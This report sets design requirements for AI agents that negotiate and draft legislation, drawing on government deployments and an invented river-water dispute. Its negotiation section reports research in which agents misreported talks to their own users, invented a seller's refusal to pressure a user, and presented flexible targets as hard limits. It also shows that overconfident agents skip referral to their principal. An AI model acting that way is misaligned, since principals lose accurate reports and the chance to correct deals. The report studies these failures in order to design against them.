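# Design requirements for AI systems that negotiate, coordinate and draft legislation

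## What it means for AI to negotiate, coordinate and draft law

Most of the work of lawmaking happens before anyone votes. Officials decide what the law should do, bargain with the people whose agreement they need, and pass the result to specialist lawyers, who draft the clauses. Software can now attempt all of these jobs. A large language model, which is trained on text to produce and analyse language, can turn a few sentences of policy into something that looks like a statute. Researchers have also built systems around such models that exchange offers or propose common terms to a group. Governments already use AI for supporting tasks in lawmaking, such as sorting replies to public consultations, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026).

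In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt distinguishes three roles that AI systems may come to play in a legal order. They can be subjects of law, because their actions comply with it or break it; consumers of law, when they use contracts and courts to get something done; and producers of law, when they write, interpret or administer it. A system that negotiates a bill and then drafts it is a producer of law, and how safe that is depends heavily on what power people give the system.

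### Agents, principals and mandates

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools or messages. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition. Leading companies also differ in emphasis. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition focuses on the model directing its own process and tool use. For lawmaking, the words "on your behalf" matter most, because the first question about a negotiating agent is whom it represents.

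Legal work illustrates the difference between an agent and a bare language model. A bare model answers a question about reservoir law from what it learned in training, so its answer may be out of date or cite a case that does not exist. An agent can break the question into parts, look up the current statute in a database, keep notes between steps and check its answer against what it found. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe these additions in *LLM Agents in Law* as remedies for the bare model's weaknesses, but they still keep a human as the final arbiter.

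The principal is the person or body the agent acts for, such as a minister, a committee or a government. The principal need not be the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and say the user may be another AI agent. In a ministry, the user may well be a junior official, or a program the official started, while the principal is the minister whose position the agent is supposed to advance.

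Lawyers have long had rules for this relationship between humans. Under the common-law definition in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), the principal agrees that the agent may affect the principal's legal relations with third parties, and keeps a right to control what the agent does. These rules fit software only loosely. Kolt's earlier article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the common law developed them around human beings. For example, whether an agent may pass work to a subagent depends on what the agent believes about the principal's consent, and it is far from clear what an AI agent "believes". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* therefore treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than trying to apply it directly.

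A mandate must set out what the principal wants, what the agent may agree to, and what it must refer back to the principal. An agent that has only the goal cannot tell a good deal from a forbidden one. If it also has limits but no instruction to refer back, it must guess whenever the other side raises something the principal did not anticipate.

### Three different jobs

In an invented example, two regions, Upland and Lowland, share a river. Upland lies upstream and controls the reservoir, and Lowland's farms depend on the water Upland releases. In dry years the two must negotiate how much water Upland releases and on what terms, and each region's water minister has an AI agent to help. City, which also draws on the river, joins the talks later. The regions' agreement then becomes a bill, which the national legislature can pass, change or reject.

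Upland and Lowland first negotiate. In a negotiation, parties with opposed interests seek terms that each prefers to no deal. More water for Lowland's fields in August means less in Upland's reservoir in September, so each side has some reason to conceal how much it would concede.

Coordination means getting many parties to align their actions, which can be hard even when their interests barely conflict. Suppose every irrigation district in Lowland would be content with any schedule for opening its gates, provided the others kept to the same one. The districts have little to negotiate, but somebody has to find a schedule, tell everyone, and give each district reason to expect that the rest will follow it. Real cases usually involve both negotiation and coordination. Once City arrives, the three parties have to divide the water and also agree on a single schedule.

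Drafting turns a policy that people have already agreed on into legal text. The ministers may all accept that Upland will release more water "in a dry year" without having settled who declares a year dry, from which measurements, and what happens if Upland disagrees. A drafter has to notice these gaps and should not fill them quietly, because some are policy choices that the ministers may find they never agreed on.

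One recent experiment shows how easily software can combine these tasks. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models debate and write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, a single model family played every character, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian and, in some sessions, an adversary. Forty sessions produced 40 draft constitutions with 627 clauses in total. The drafts shared familiar core provisions, such as due process and protection against arbitrary termination, but the other provisions varied considerably by model family. One family gave half of its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while another gave them only 12 per cent.

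Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the method could assist human lawmaking but should not be treated as an autonomous replacement for it. The models tended to extend familiar legal ideas without working through what the new situation changed. They also did not add provisions concerning humans when the prompt left them out. The characters represented no one, so the debate had no principals or mandates and was not a negotiation in the sense above. The experiment provides evidence about drafting and about what models put into legal text, but little evidence about whether an agent can represent Lowland.

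### How a law is made

Procedures differ between countries, but the United Kingdom documents its own unusually fully and will do as a model.

Legislation begins with a policy choice. A UK department that wants a bill must bid for a place in the government's programme, and the committee that manages the programme usually receives about twice as many bids as there are places, according to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). The committee considers, among other things, whether the department could get a similar result without a new Act. The department also normally publishes its proposals early so that the public and interested groups can respond. Sometimes the government publishes a draft bill so that a parliamentary committee can take evidence on it before the formal process starts.

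Bargaining over a bill happens at several stages. The department must settle costs with the Treasury and policy with other ministers. If the bill covers matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, it will usually need the consent of the legislature there. Ministers may bargain again months later, offering to change the bill to avoid losing a vote. An AI agent that helps negotiate a law may therefore have work to do long after the first deal, on a text that has since changed.

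The next step is to write drafting instructions, the statement of policy from which a drafter writes legal text. According to the official guidance *Legislative process*, policy officials first write instructions for their department's lawyers, who use them to instruct the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose specialists write government bills. The instructions explain the background, the current law and what the bill should change. Ministers on the relevant Cabinet committee must agree the policy before instructions go to the drafters.

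Usually at least two drafters work on a bill. They ask questions, send a draft, receive comments and revise. Some of this is probably slow, but each handover gives a different person the chance to notice that the policy makes no sense. A system that turned a minister's wishes into finished clauses in one step would save time, but it would also remove those chances unless its designers added other checks.

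Scrutiny and amendment then take place in Parliament, where each House debates the principles of the bill, examines it line by line in committee, and considers amendments. Ministers must return to their colleagues for agreement to any significant change of policy. Both Houses must accept the same text, so the bill may pass between them several times. Adoption is the formal act that turns a draft into law. For a UK bill, this is Royal Assent, the monarch's approval, given after both Houses have passed the text.

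People then have to apply the Act. Many provisions don't take effect until after Royal Assent, commonly two months later, and the responsible department should review how the Act has worked after three to five years. A clause that looked fine in committee may turn out to have an unwelcome meaning when it is first applied in a real drought.

The stages above produce primary legislation, the laws that a legislature itself passes. Secondary legislation consists of rules that the executive makes under powers those laws give it. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* explains that the "parent" Act specifies what the rules may do, who may make them and usually the procedure for making them. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Primary and Secondary Legislation* notes that Acts often contain only a broad framework and leave the detail to secondary legislation. The water Act might require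 extra releases in a dry year and leave a minister to define "dry year" by regulation, a detail that can decide who gets the water. Some Acts even let ministers amend primary legislation by secondary legislation. UK lawyers call these Henry VIII powers, and the UK government tells departments to give them particular attention. If a government ever lets software make rules directly, it seems more likely to start with routine regulations than with a major Act.

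### Four levels of autonomy

How much an AI system may do on its own can vary at any of these stages. Four levels are enough for lawmaking:

1. Answering. The system responds to questions. An official asks which laws govern the reservoir, and the system tells her.
2. Proposing. The system produces terms or text, such as a release schedule or a draft clause, which have no effect until a person takes them up.
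3. Acting within limits. The system sends offers or circulates drafts without asking each time, stays inside its mandate and reports back. A person must still approve the final deal.
4. Binding. The system's acceptance commits its principal, and nobody approves it first.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales like this to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own version for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, an approver steps in only where the agent needs permission, and an observer can do little more than watch.

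Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a crude one run all night unattended. This seems right, and it means that a government using an agent in lawmaking does not have to give it more power just because it has become better at the work.

Their scale tracks how involved the user is, whereas the four levels above track how the system's output can affect people's obligations. A program that writes draft constitutions unattended is highly autonomous in their sense, but its drafts bind nobody. Even a simple script that accepts any offer above a fixed threshold operates at the binding level if its acceptance counts as the minister's.

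*Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a more general objection to scales of this sort. It criticizes official definitions that use the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" for placing a chatbot and a system that can operate other software on one spectrum, as though they differed only in how much a human is present. They also differ in engineering and risk. The same objection applies to the four levels. The step from proposing to acting is already large, because an offer that reaches the other side irreversibly reveals something about Lowland's position. The step to binding is even larger, for a reason that is more legal than technical.

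### Why binding is different for law

If a farmer lets a software agent buy seed and it pays too much, the farmer bears the loss. He chose to use the agent, and the seller chose to deal with it, so the familiar idea of agency, in which a principal consents to have an agent act for him, more or less fits.

Suppose Lowland's agent accepts a clause allowing Upland to cut releases at short notice. If the acceptance commits only Lowland's minister to support the clause, the damage is serious, but the legislature can still refuse to pass it. If the acceptance itself makes the clause law, it binds people who never chose the agent, including some who have never heard of it. The farmers who lose their water, for example, cannot decline the deal, even though they did not appoint the agent or set its mandate.

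Citizens do not choose the officials who draft their laws, and many of them voted against the minister, so personal consent to the drafter cannot be what matters. But in a working democracy, at least, people whom citizens can question and eventually remove must decide on the text before it binds anyone. An agent at the binding level takes that decision away. Kolt makes the related point that if a legal theory grounds the legitimacy of legal institutions in their human origins, law written by AI agents puts that ground in doubt. Whether a constitution would allow such a delegation at all is a separate legal question.

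The levels describe formal arrangements, and practice can come to differ from them. If a minister signs every draft unread, a system formally limited to proposing is in effect making binding decisions.

### What counts as a design requirement

In this report, a design requirement is a condition that someone can test. "The agent should respect its mandate" is too vague to test. A testable version is "When an offer falls outside the mandate, the agent does not accept it and refers it to the minister." A tester can send the agent a few hundred such offers, some worded to look harmless, and count how often it accepts.

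Some requirements can be checked without an experiment. If a named official must approve each clause before a bill goes to the legislature, an auditor can check the signatures. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves, which would allow a requirement to specify a level of autonomy. But nobody can test whether a division of water is "fair" until the parties define the word, and Upland and Lowland may well define it differently. Passing a test is also limited evidence, because an agent that refuses several hundred bad offers may accept the next one, especially if the other side has learned how the test works.

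## What governments already let AI do in lawmaking

All the deployments described below are at the first two of the four levels, answering and proposing. Their results differ much more. The Canadian province of Alberta has an Act in force that AI helped to draft, while the United Arab Emirates is still building its system, though its programme has had some of the boldest headlines.

### Sorting, summarising and explaining

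The least ambitious systems help officials process documents. During a review of the British water sector in 2025, an in-house tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 submissions into themes in about two hours. According to government figures that Stokel-Walker reports, the run cost £240 and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. If the 22 hours is the total for all the experts, they spent less than two seconds per submission, so they must have checked the themes or a sample rather than read everything.

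The Italian Senate uses software to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible filibustering. Staff then compare the substance. The lower house backs the GENAI4LEX-B project, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Both tools analyse text that people wrote, but a grouping can still mislead. Suppose one amendment to the water bill requires Upland to release water "within seven days" of a drought declaration, and another "within seven days of a request". The second lets Upland wait until somebody asks, but a program could easily treat the two as duplicates, and a hurried official might read only the first.

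Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a program called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative material. *Distilled Law, Part 2*, a survey of such projects by the law firm Fasken, reports that the Chamber is adding an internal chatbot to give information about procedures and services, which is another use at the answering level. The Chamber is also making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. These general-purpose models can draft clauses as well as explain procedures, so the level depends on what staff ask them to do.

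In a 2025 trial, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, used AI to write first drafts of explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause accounts of what a bill does. The office was worried about over-reliance on the AI and about keeping control of its data. The notes are not law, so a mistake in one doesn't directly change anyone's obligations, but it could mislead a member who has no time to work through the clause and relies on the note when voting.

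### An Act in force in Alberta

Alberta's government decided to use AI to help draft a legal definition of "Alberta Whisky". The minister responsible, Dale Nally, thought whisky was a suitable test because no lives depended on it. The Canadian Press asked every province and territory whether it had used AI to draft legislation. All except Ontario replied, and none of those that did had used it before, according to Castanet's *Alberta minister reportedly putting together first AI-generated legislation in Canada*.

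Another Alberta minister, Nate Glubish, described the procedure in advance in *Using AI to Draft Legislation*. He said the system would analyse whisky rules from Scotland, Ireland, the United States and Canada and write initial legislative language based on them. Alberta's legislative drafters would then review every clause, justice ministry lawyers would look for errors and unintended consequences, and the bill would go through Cabinet and the legislature as usual. Glubish was partly defending himself against a petition to remove him from office, which accused him of advancing "AI-generated legislation without public consultation". The province had consulted distillers, farmers and tourism associations in the autumn of 2025, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta Whisky Act engagement*.

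Nally tabled the bill on 31 March 2026. It reserves the label for whisky made in the province from Alberta water, with at least two-thirds of the grain grown there. The Act took effect on 21 May, according to Fasken's *Distilled Law, Part 1* (2026). Officials and legislative counsel remained responsible for reviewing, revising and approving the text throughout, so the system's role was to propose it.

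It is much less clear how much of the Act the system wrote. Glubish had said that AI would draft the initial text, but by the time the bill reached the legislature, Nally was describing a smaller role. Global News' *Alberta government tables legislation to designate official Alberta whisky label* (2026) reports him saying that the government had used AI to analyse data and produce "building blocks", and that the final text combined human and machine work. Neither minister identified a clause that AI had originally written.

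Glubish also claimed that AI could cut the time needed to develop legislation by up to 80 per cent. He made that forecast before there was a bill, and it can't be checked without a similar Act drafted by hand for comparison. Randy Goebel, a computing scientist at the University of Alberta who favours such tools, told Castanet that the mock legislation in his own research had needed changes. Whisky is also about as easy a test as a government could choose, since several countries already have rules to copy. It was a sensible place to start, but people drafting a law to divide a river's water between two hostile regions would have no such rules to work from.

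### Cutting regulations in Virginia

Virginia used AI on secondary legislation, mainly to remove it. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a review of the state's regulations using software from Vulcan Technologies, a startup with a three-month contract worth $150,000. The software gathers the state's regulations together with state and federal law and divides them into separate provisions. Large numbers of AI agents then identify possible changes and draft them, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025). The software also checks whether a statute still authorises each regulation, according to Reason.

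State agencies receive the resulting reports and decide what to cut, so here too the AI only proposes changes. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, has larger ambitions. He told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and carry out the will of elected officials.

Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Achievements* claims that Virginia has cut or streamlined over 119,000 requirements, more than 35.7 per cent of the total. The office had already reached 26.8 per cent before the AI review, according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), and officials had done that work by hand, line by line. Youngkin put the count at 89,000 when he announced the AI review, which leaves roughly 30,000 for the period after it. The published total doesn't separate the cuts that software suggested from those that officials found.

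The number of requirements cut is a crude measure. A single change, to the rules on access to state highways, accounted for 21,684 of the first 89,000. Cary Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that much of the deleted text may be text nobody reads any more. Other cuts affect people's lives. One of the earlier changes allowed builders to make stairs narrower and taller, and whether that was wise depends on how safe the stairs are to use. Deleting a rule changes the law just as adding one does, so an AI system that proposes deletions needs the same review as one that proposes new clauses.

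Vulcan says that the US Department of Education also uses its tools. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that the federal government plans to have Google's Gemini draft transport regulations.

### A bill under review in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, has given AI a larger role in a more contentious bill. In November 2026 its deputy speaker, Dinara Zakiyeva, presented a bill on children's digital and information safety as the first that deputies had drafted with AI-Quryltai, the parliament's own platform.

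According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, the platform first assessed how safe children are online, and the deputies drafting the bill received the findings. The assessment used citizens' appeals, the concerns of parents and experts, a risk assessment, and practice in other countries. A specially trained legal model, built on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts, then helped write the text and checked for possible contradictions.

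The resulting amendments, more than 120 in all, would require companies to label and verify digital products, including games, and would let the authorities block those that break the rules. Children would not see unlabelled or unverified products. The bill would also introduce children's identity cards with photographs, according to Kazpravda.kz's *В Казахстане изменили правила для онлайн-игр и маркетплейсов*. The article describes a draft, although its headline means that Kazakhstan has already changed its rules for online games and marketplaces.

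Accounts differ on how the legal model uses the database, which affects how easily a deputy can check its proposals. Qazinform describes a model that "integrates" the database, whereas *В парламенте Казахстана рассказали о разработанном с помощью ИИ законопроекте*, an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт, says the model was trained on the acts. If the model looks up an act when it needs one, a deputy can ask to see the act behind each proposal. If it only learned from the acts in training, it may get them wrong, and the deputy has to find the right one herself.

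Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that the deputies drafting the bill reviewed and refined every proposal from the AI-Quryltai platform, with help from invited lawyers and security experts. The bill went to the government for its opinion, and a parliamentary working group will keep refining it. It is not yet law. AI-Quryltai is at the proposing level.

Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, says that AI "does not determine the content of public policy". That is formally right, because deputies make the decisions. But Zakiyeva credited the platform with helping to develop the measures, and whether to hide all unverified games from children is a policy question. The platform had also supplied the assessment of the problem that the measures address, so it helped to define both the problem and the response. Deputies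 who review the text may therefore never think of an option that is missing from the assessment.

Qazinform does not report how many of the platform's proposals the deputies rejected or substantially rewrote. If they rejected a third, the review was probably real, but if they accepted everything with small changes to the wording, an outsider could not tell whether the platform was very good or the deputies had not looked hard enough. A parliament that wants others to trust its review should record these numbers for each bill.

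Besides analysing public problems and preparing legal text, AI-Quryltai is supposed to screen bills for corruption risks and conflicts of interest, forecast their effects, and monitor how courts and officials apply the resulting laws. The platform is still in development and pilot testing, and the parliament has set up a laboratory where legislators, experts and developers evaluate the tools. Each function seems useful on its own, but if modules share a model or its data, the one that reviews a bill could miss the same problems as the one that drafted it. The developers should test whether that happens before deputies rely on one module to check another.

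Russia is at an earlier stage. Эксперт reports that the chairman of the State Duma's committee on digital development said the committee will acquire an AI agent to work on all legislative initiatives.

### A system still in development in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2025 the UAE announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office, attached to the Cabinet's secretariat, and an AI system for drafting and revising laws. Officials projected that the system could make the legislative cycle up to 70 per cent faster, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. Some newspapers treated the system as already working, and The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) also said that officials expected it to "automate 70% of lawmaking". That is a very different claim, because a government could shorten the cycle a great deal by speeding up research and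 consultation while people still wrote every clause.

No one had measured the 70 per cent figure either. The following month, the Cabinet's secretariat told officials that the system "will be designed and built" and that it expected the lawmaking cycle to shorten from months to weeks. People would remain responsible for approving and issuing laws, according to the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

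A government white paper followed in January 2026, which the secretariat prepared with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. Its central idea is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws that also tracks how they work in practice. The system would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. Humans would decide at every critical point, under a framework called "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* notes that the paper also puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". That is a good principle, but officials keep repeating a figure about speed.

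The system was still not in use by 20 November 2026. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was working on it and hoped to open it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The system would use existing laws, court judgments, data from government services and public opinion to identify gaps and suggest drafts, which specialists would review. She gave the 70 per cent as a target. Two searches found no UAE law that anyone had traced to the system. A law drafted with it could still exist, because a government need not reveal how it drafted a text, but finding none fits Al Hammadi's timetable.

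The drafting part of the plan belongs at the proposing level, but another part could go further. The secretariat's 2025 list of functions included "immediately enforcing" laws through a direct connection to government databases. At present, an official reads the rule that Upland must release more water in a dry year, looks at the measurements and decides whether the rule applies. A connected system could apply its own interpretation immediately. The legislature would have approved the rule, but no person would have approved the interpretation that determines whether a farmer downstream gets the extra water.

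Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues business licences. She said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and to object to a wrong or biased decision. Automatic enforcement of any law would need at least those two protections, and a way to suspend a decision while someone hears the objection.

### Bargaining and binding

None of these governments lets an AI system adopt law or commit the state without human approval. But they all chose to publicise what they were doing, so there may be exceptions elsewhere.

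Albania has come closest, in appearance, to putting an AI system at the binding level. Its government gave Diella, the virtual assistant on its public services website, a cabinet-level post as minister of state for artificial intelligence. According to Fasken, Diella's job is to improve access to online services and help digitise documents and state processes. Castanet reports that the government also wanted to tackle corruption. Neither source describes Diella approving legislation, and a ministerial title alone does not put a system at the binding level.

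None of these systems negotiates, either. The Italian Senate's software sorts amendments, which are often moves in a political bargain, but it makes no offers. The closest example of AI helping with bargaining comes from an individual legislator, Monique Priestley of the Vermont House of Representatives. She told McQue that she uses language models to reduce long bills to a few clear sentences for colleagues she is trying to persuade.

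Treaty, trade and climate talks would be a harder setting because the parties are separate states, with no shared legislature to repair a bad concession afterwards. The domestic cases provide no evidence about how AI performs there, either as an adviser to diplomats or as a negotiator. If Lowland's minister in the river dispute let her agent send Upland even one offer without asking her first, she would be giving it more freedom than any of these governments has given its AI.

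## Telling an agent what it may agree to

Before letting her agent send Upland an offer, Lowland's minister would have to tell it the terms. She knows things that nobody has written down, such as which promises Upland broke last time and how much her colleagues will tolerate, but the agent has only the information it is given. Incomplete briefings cause odd mistakes even when little is at stake. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings after short interviews, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned.

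### From wishes to a mandate

The work starts with an interview, in which the minister asks for more water in August, notice before Upland cuts the flow, and a low price. She will probably leave out what seems obvious to her, and she can't mention what hasn't occurred to her. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, tests both kinds of omission with simulated users. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, scored 0.80 out of 1 on firm requirements that the user had not volunteered, but only 0.23 on wishes that the user formed after the agent mentioned a product feature.

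People form some preferences only after they see an option, so asking more questions at the start cannot reveal them. Lowland's minister may not want live readings from Upland's reservoir gauge until she sees another region's agreement that provides them. The interviewer should therefore show her terms from other water agreements as well as ask what she wants.

The interviewer then ranks the issues and gives them weights. In the experiments of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), for example, each agent's preferences are a private weighted sum over the features of a contract. Suppose Lowland's minister gives 60 points to the full August release she wants, 25 to a month's notice of any cut and 15 to the lowest price, with proportionate credit for getting part of each. The score of a deal is then

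60 × water + 25 × notice + 15 × price,

where each quantity runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything she asked for).

The same scale gives the reservation value, the lowest score a party would accept rather than have no deal. If the talks fail, the existing arrangements continue. Lowland would then get three-quarters of the water it wants, worth 45 points, and a little notice, worth 5. The agent should therefore refuse any deal that scores below 50.

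Now Upland offers half the water, a full month's notice and the lowest price. That scores 30 + 25 + 15 = 70, so the agent accepts. But half the water is too little to keep Lowland's orchards alive, and the minister would much prefer no deal. The scoring fails because it treats each issue separately, so enough notice and a good enough price can always make up for missing water.

A forbidden term fixes this case by barring the agent from agreeing to less than 70 per cent of the August release. But the ban is crude, because the minister would certainly want to hear about it if Upland offered 69 per cent and a new reservoir. The agent should therefore refer any offer below that limit to her, without accepting it or rejecting it for good.

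### Testing the mandate on sample deals

The minister would spot the orchard problem at once in a sample deal, but probably not in a list of weights. Her officials could invent thirty deals, including some close to the reservation value and some with odd combinations of terms, and ask her to mark each one "accept", "refuse" or "ask me". They would then compare her answers with the results the mandate produces, find out why any differ, and correct the mandate. They would need new deals for the next round, because a mandate adjusted to fit the first thirty answers will fit them even if it gets other deals wrong.

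This also loses information. Thirty deals cover a tiny part of what Upland might propose, and a minister who marks invented deals quickly may choose differently when a deal is real and will be in the newspapers the next day.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of deals on which the minister's judgment matches the mandate. Averages like this can overstate how well an agent does. In the travel tasks of *AcCoRD*, where users had about eleven preferences each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 on average, but only 21 per cent of its results satisfied every preference. No model reached 30 per cent on the stricter measure in either set of tasks. Newer models have since overtaken all five that were tested, and may do better. The gap would still matter for a bill, because a deal that meets ten of a minister's eleven conditions could bring down her government by failing the other one.

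Officials should also count the two kinds of disagreement separately. If the agent, following its mandate, rejects a deal the minister would have taken, Lowland may lose an opportunity. If it accepts one she would have refused, she has to repudiate her own agent or defend terms she never wanted.

An agent can also depart from its user's wishes once the talks begin. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a fixed description of their user's preferences with agents that could consult a simulated user throughout. Over 11,200 runs with eight models, parties with a responsive user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. When the user gave a proper briefing but afterwards sent only neutral replies, the gain was 7.0 per cent. A good briefing therefore provided roughly half the benefit of a responsive user, at least in these games. But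 there was no significant gain in the two games where the players divided several kinds of goods that each valued differently, which are probably the most similar to negotiating a bill with many clauses.

Having a user available also made the agents more likely to present a flexible wish to the other side as a fixed limit. They did so in 17.4 per cent of runs with a user and 2.9 per cent without one. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent then told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. If Lowland's agent did this, Upland might walk away from a deal that the minister would have been glad to sign.

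Agents also misreported the talks to their own users in about 13 per cent of runs. The rate was 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the choice of model matters. In one run, an agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. A minister who relies on her agent's summary could approve a deal based on a false account of it, so she should see Upland's original words beside the summary whenever the agent refers an offer to her.

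### When the agent should ask

No mandate covers everything, so the agent also needs an escalation rule, which fixes when it must stop and ask its principal. A simple version compares two costs. The agent asks when

chance of misreading the principal × loss if it has misread her > cost of asking.

Suppose that interrupting the minister does 1 unit of harm. Upland proposes to shorten the notice period in return for a lower price, and the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has misjudged how she would see the exchange. A misjudgement would do 30 units of harm, so the expected harm of going ahead is 3 units. That is more than the harm of interrupting her, so the agent asks. Upland then wants to send its bills on a different day of the month. The chance of a misjudgement is 5 per cent and the harm would be 10 units, so the expected harm is only 0.5 units and the agent goes ahead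 without asking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express the same rule as a threshold. An agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. The threshold is therefore about 97 per cent for trading notice for price and 90 per cent for the billing date. They prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate and the person it asks answers correctly.

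The quantities in the rule depend on the circumstances. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting without asking may be best when the user can easily correct the result. The minister can correct a draft schedule that only she has seen. She can also withdraw an offer to Upland, but Upland will remember how far she was willing to go, and the agent should count that as part of the loss. It should also ask before it sends the offer, not wait until it is about to sign the deal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that no frontier model in its tests naturally asked at the best time. Some asked too often, in up to 52 per cent of sessions, and others never asked.

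The burden of asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as shared among several tasks, and notes that an agent waiting for an answer can do work that doesn't depend on it. Lowland's agent could save its small questions for one daily message and work on the release schedule in the meantime.

### The agent marks its own work

The rule's weak point is its reliance on the agent's own estimate of the chance of a misreading. If the true chance is 10 per cent but the agent puts it at 3 per cent, it multiplies 3 per cent by 30, gets 0.9, and sends the offer without asking, as the rule allows.

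Errors of this size are common. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate whether agents built on the same model had completed 100 coding tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77 per cent, but the true rate was 22 per cent. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the share of failed tasks that got a confident pass from 72 to 45 per cent. That instruction is easy to add, but it leaves nearly half of the failures undetected. Programmers can run tests to find out whether code works, but no test can show whether a clause is what the minister wanted, so an agent's error there may be harder to discover.

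The eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested also differed in when they asked instead of acting. On decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, GPT-5-mini tended to act unless its accuracy fell to about 53 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to ask until its accuracy reached 91 per cent. A ministry that replaced one model with another could therefore give its agent far more freedom in practice without changing the mandate.

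Training helps with part of the problem. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to work through the cost comparison step by step, it made almost perfect decisions, even on a type of task it had not seen in training. But they had given it an accuracy figure for each case. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its decisions were right about 84 per cent of the time. It had learned to apply the rule, which is easier than estimating its own accuracy. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) argues that no choice of threshold can recover the referrals that a confidently wrong agent fails to make.

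*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that confidence scores still helped to rank cases, although they could not be used as probabilities without recalibration against results. Lowland's officials could make the agent refer the one-fifth of its decisions that it is least confident about, whatever scores it gives them. They could also check a random sample of the rest to learn how often it misreads the minister. Some subjects, such as anything that affects the orchards, should always go to her.

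### When the principal is a group

So far the minister has had one set of wishes, which the agent might misread. A coalition or a parliament may have no single set to read. Suppose three parties of equal size govern Lowland, and Upland is willing to give way on only one issue. The parties rank the issues like this:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Water | Price | Notice |
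| Towns | Price | Notice | Water |
| Greens | Notice | Water | Price |

The coalition prefers water to price by two to one, because Farmers and Greens prefer water. Farmers and Towns prefer price to notice, and Towns and Greens prefer notice to water. Every option therefore loses to another, although each party's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

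When an agent has to find "what the coalition wants", its answer will depend on the order in which it compares the options. If it compares water with price first, water wins and then loses to notice. If it starts with price and notice, price wins and then loses to water. If it starts with notice and water, notice wins and then loses to price. Whoever chooses the order therefore chooses Lowland's policy, and if nobody has thought about the order, the agent or the programmer who wrote its comparison routine will make that choice.

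Adding up points does not avoid the problem, because somebody must decide how much each party's points count, and each party has a reason to exaggerate. Cycles would not arise if the parties disagreed only about how much water to demand and each preferred amounts closer to its own ideal, since the middle party's ideal amount would beat any other. But a bill that combines water, money and notice gives them much more to disagree about.

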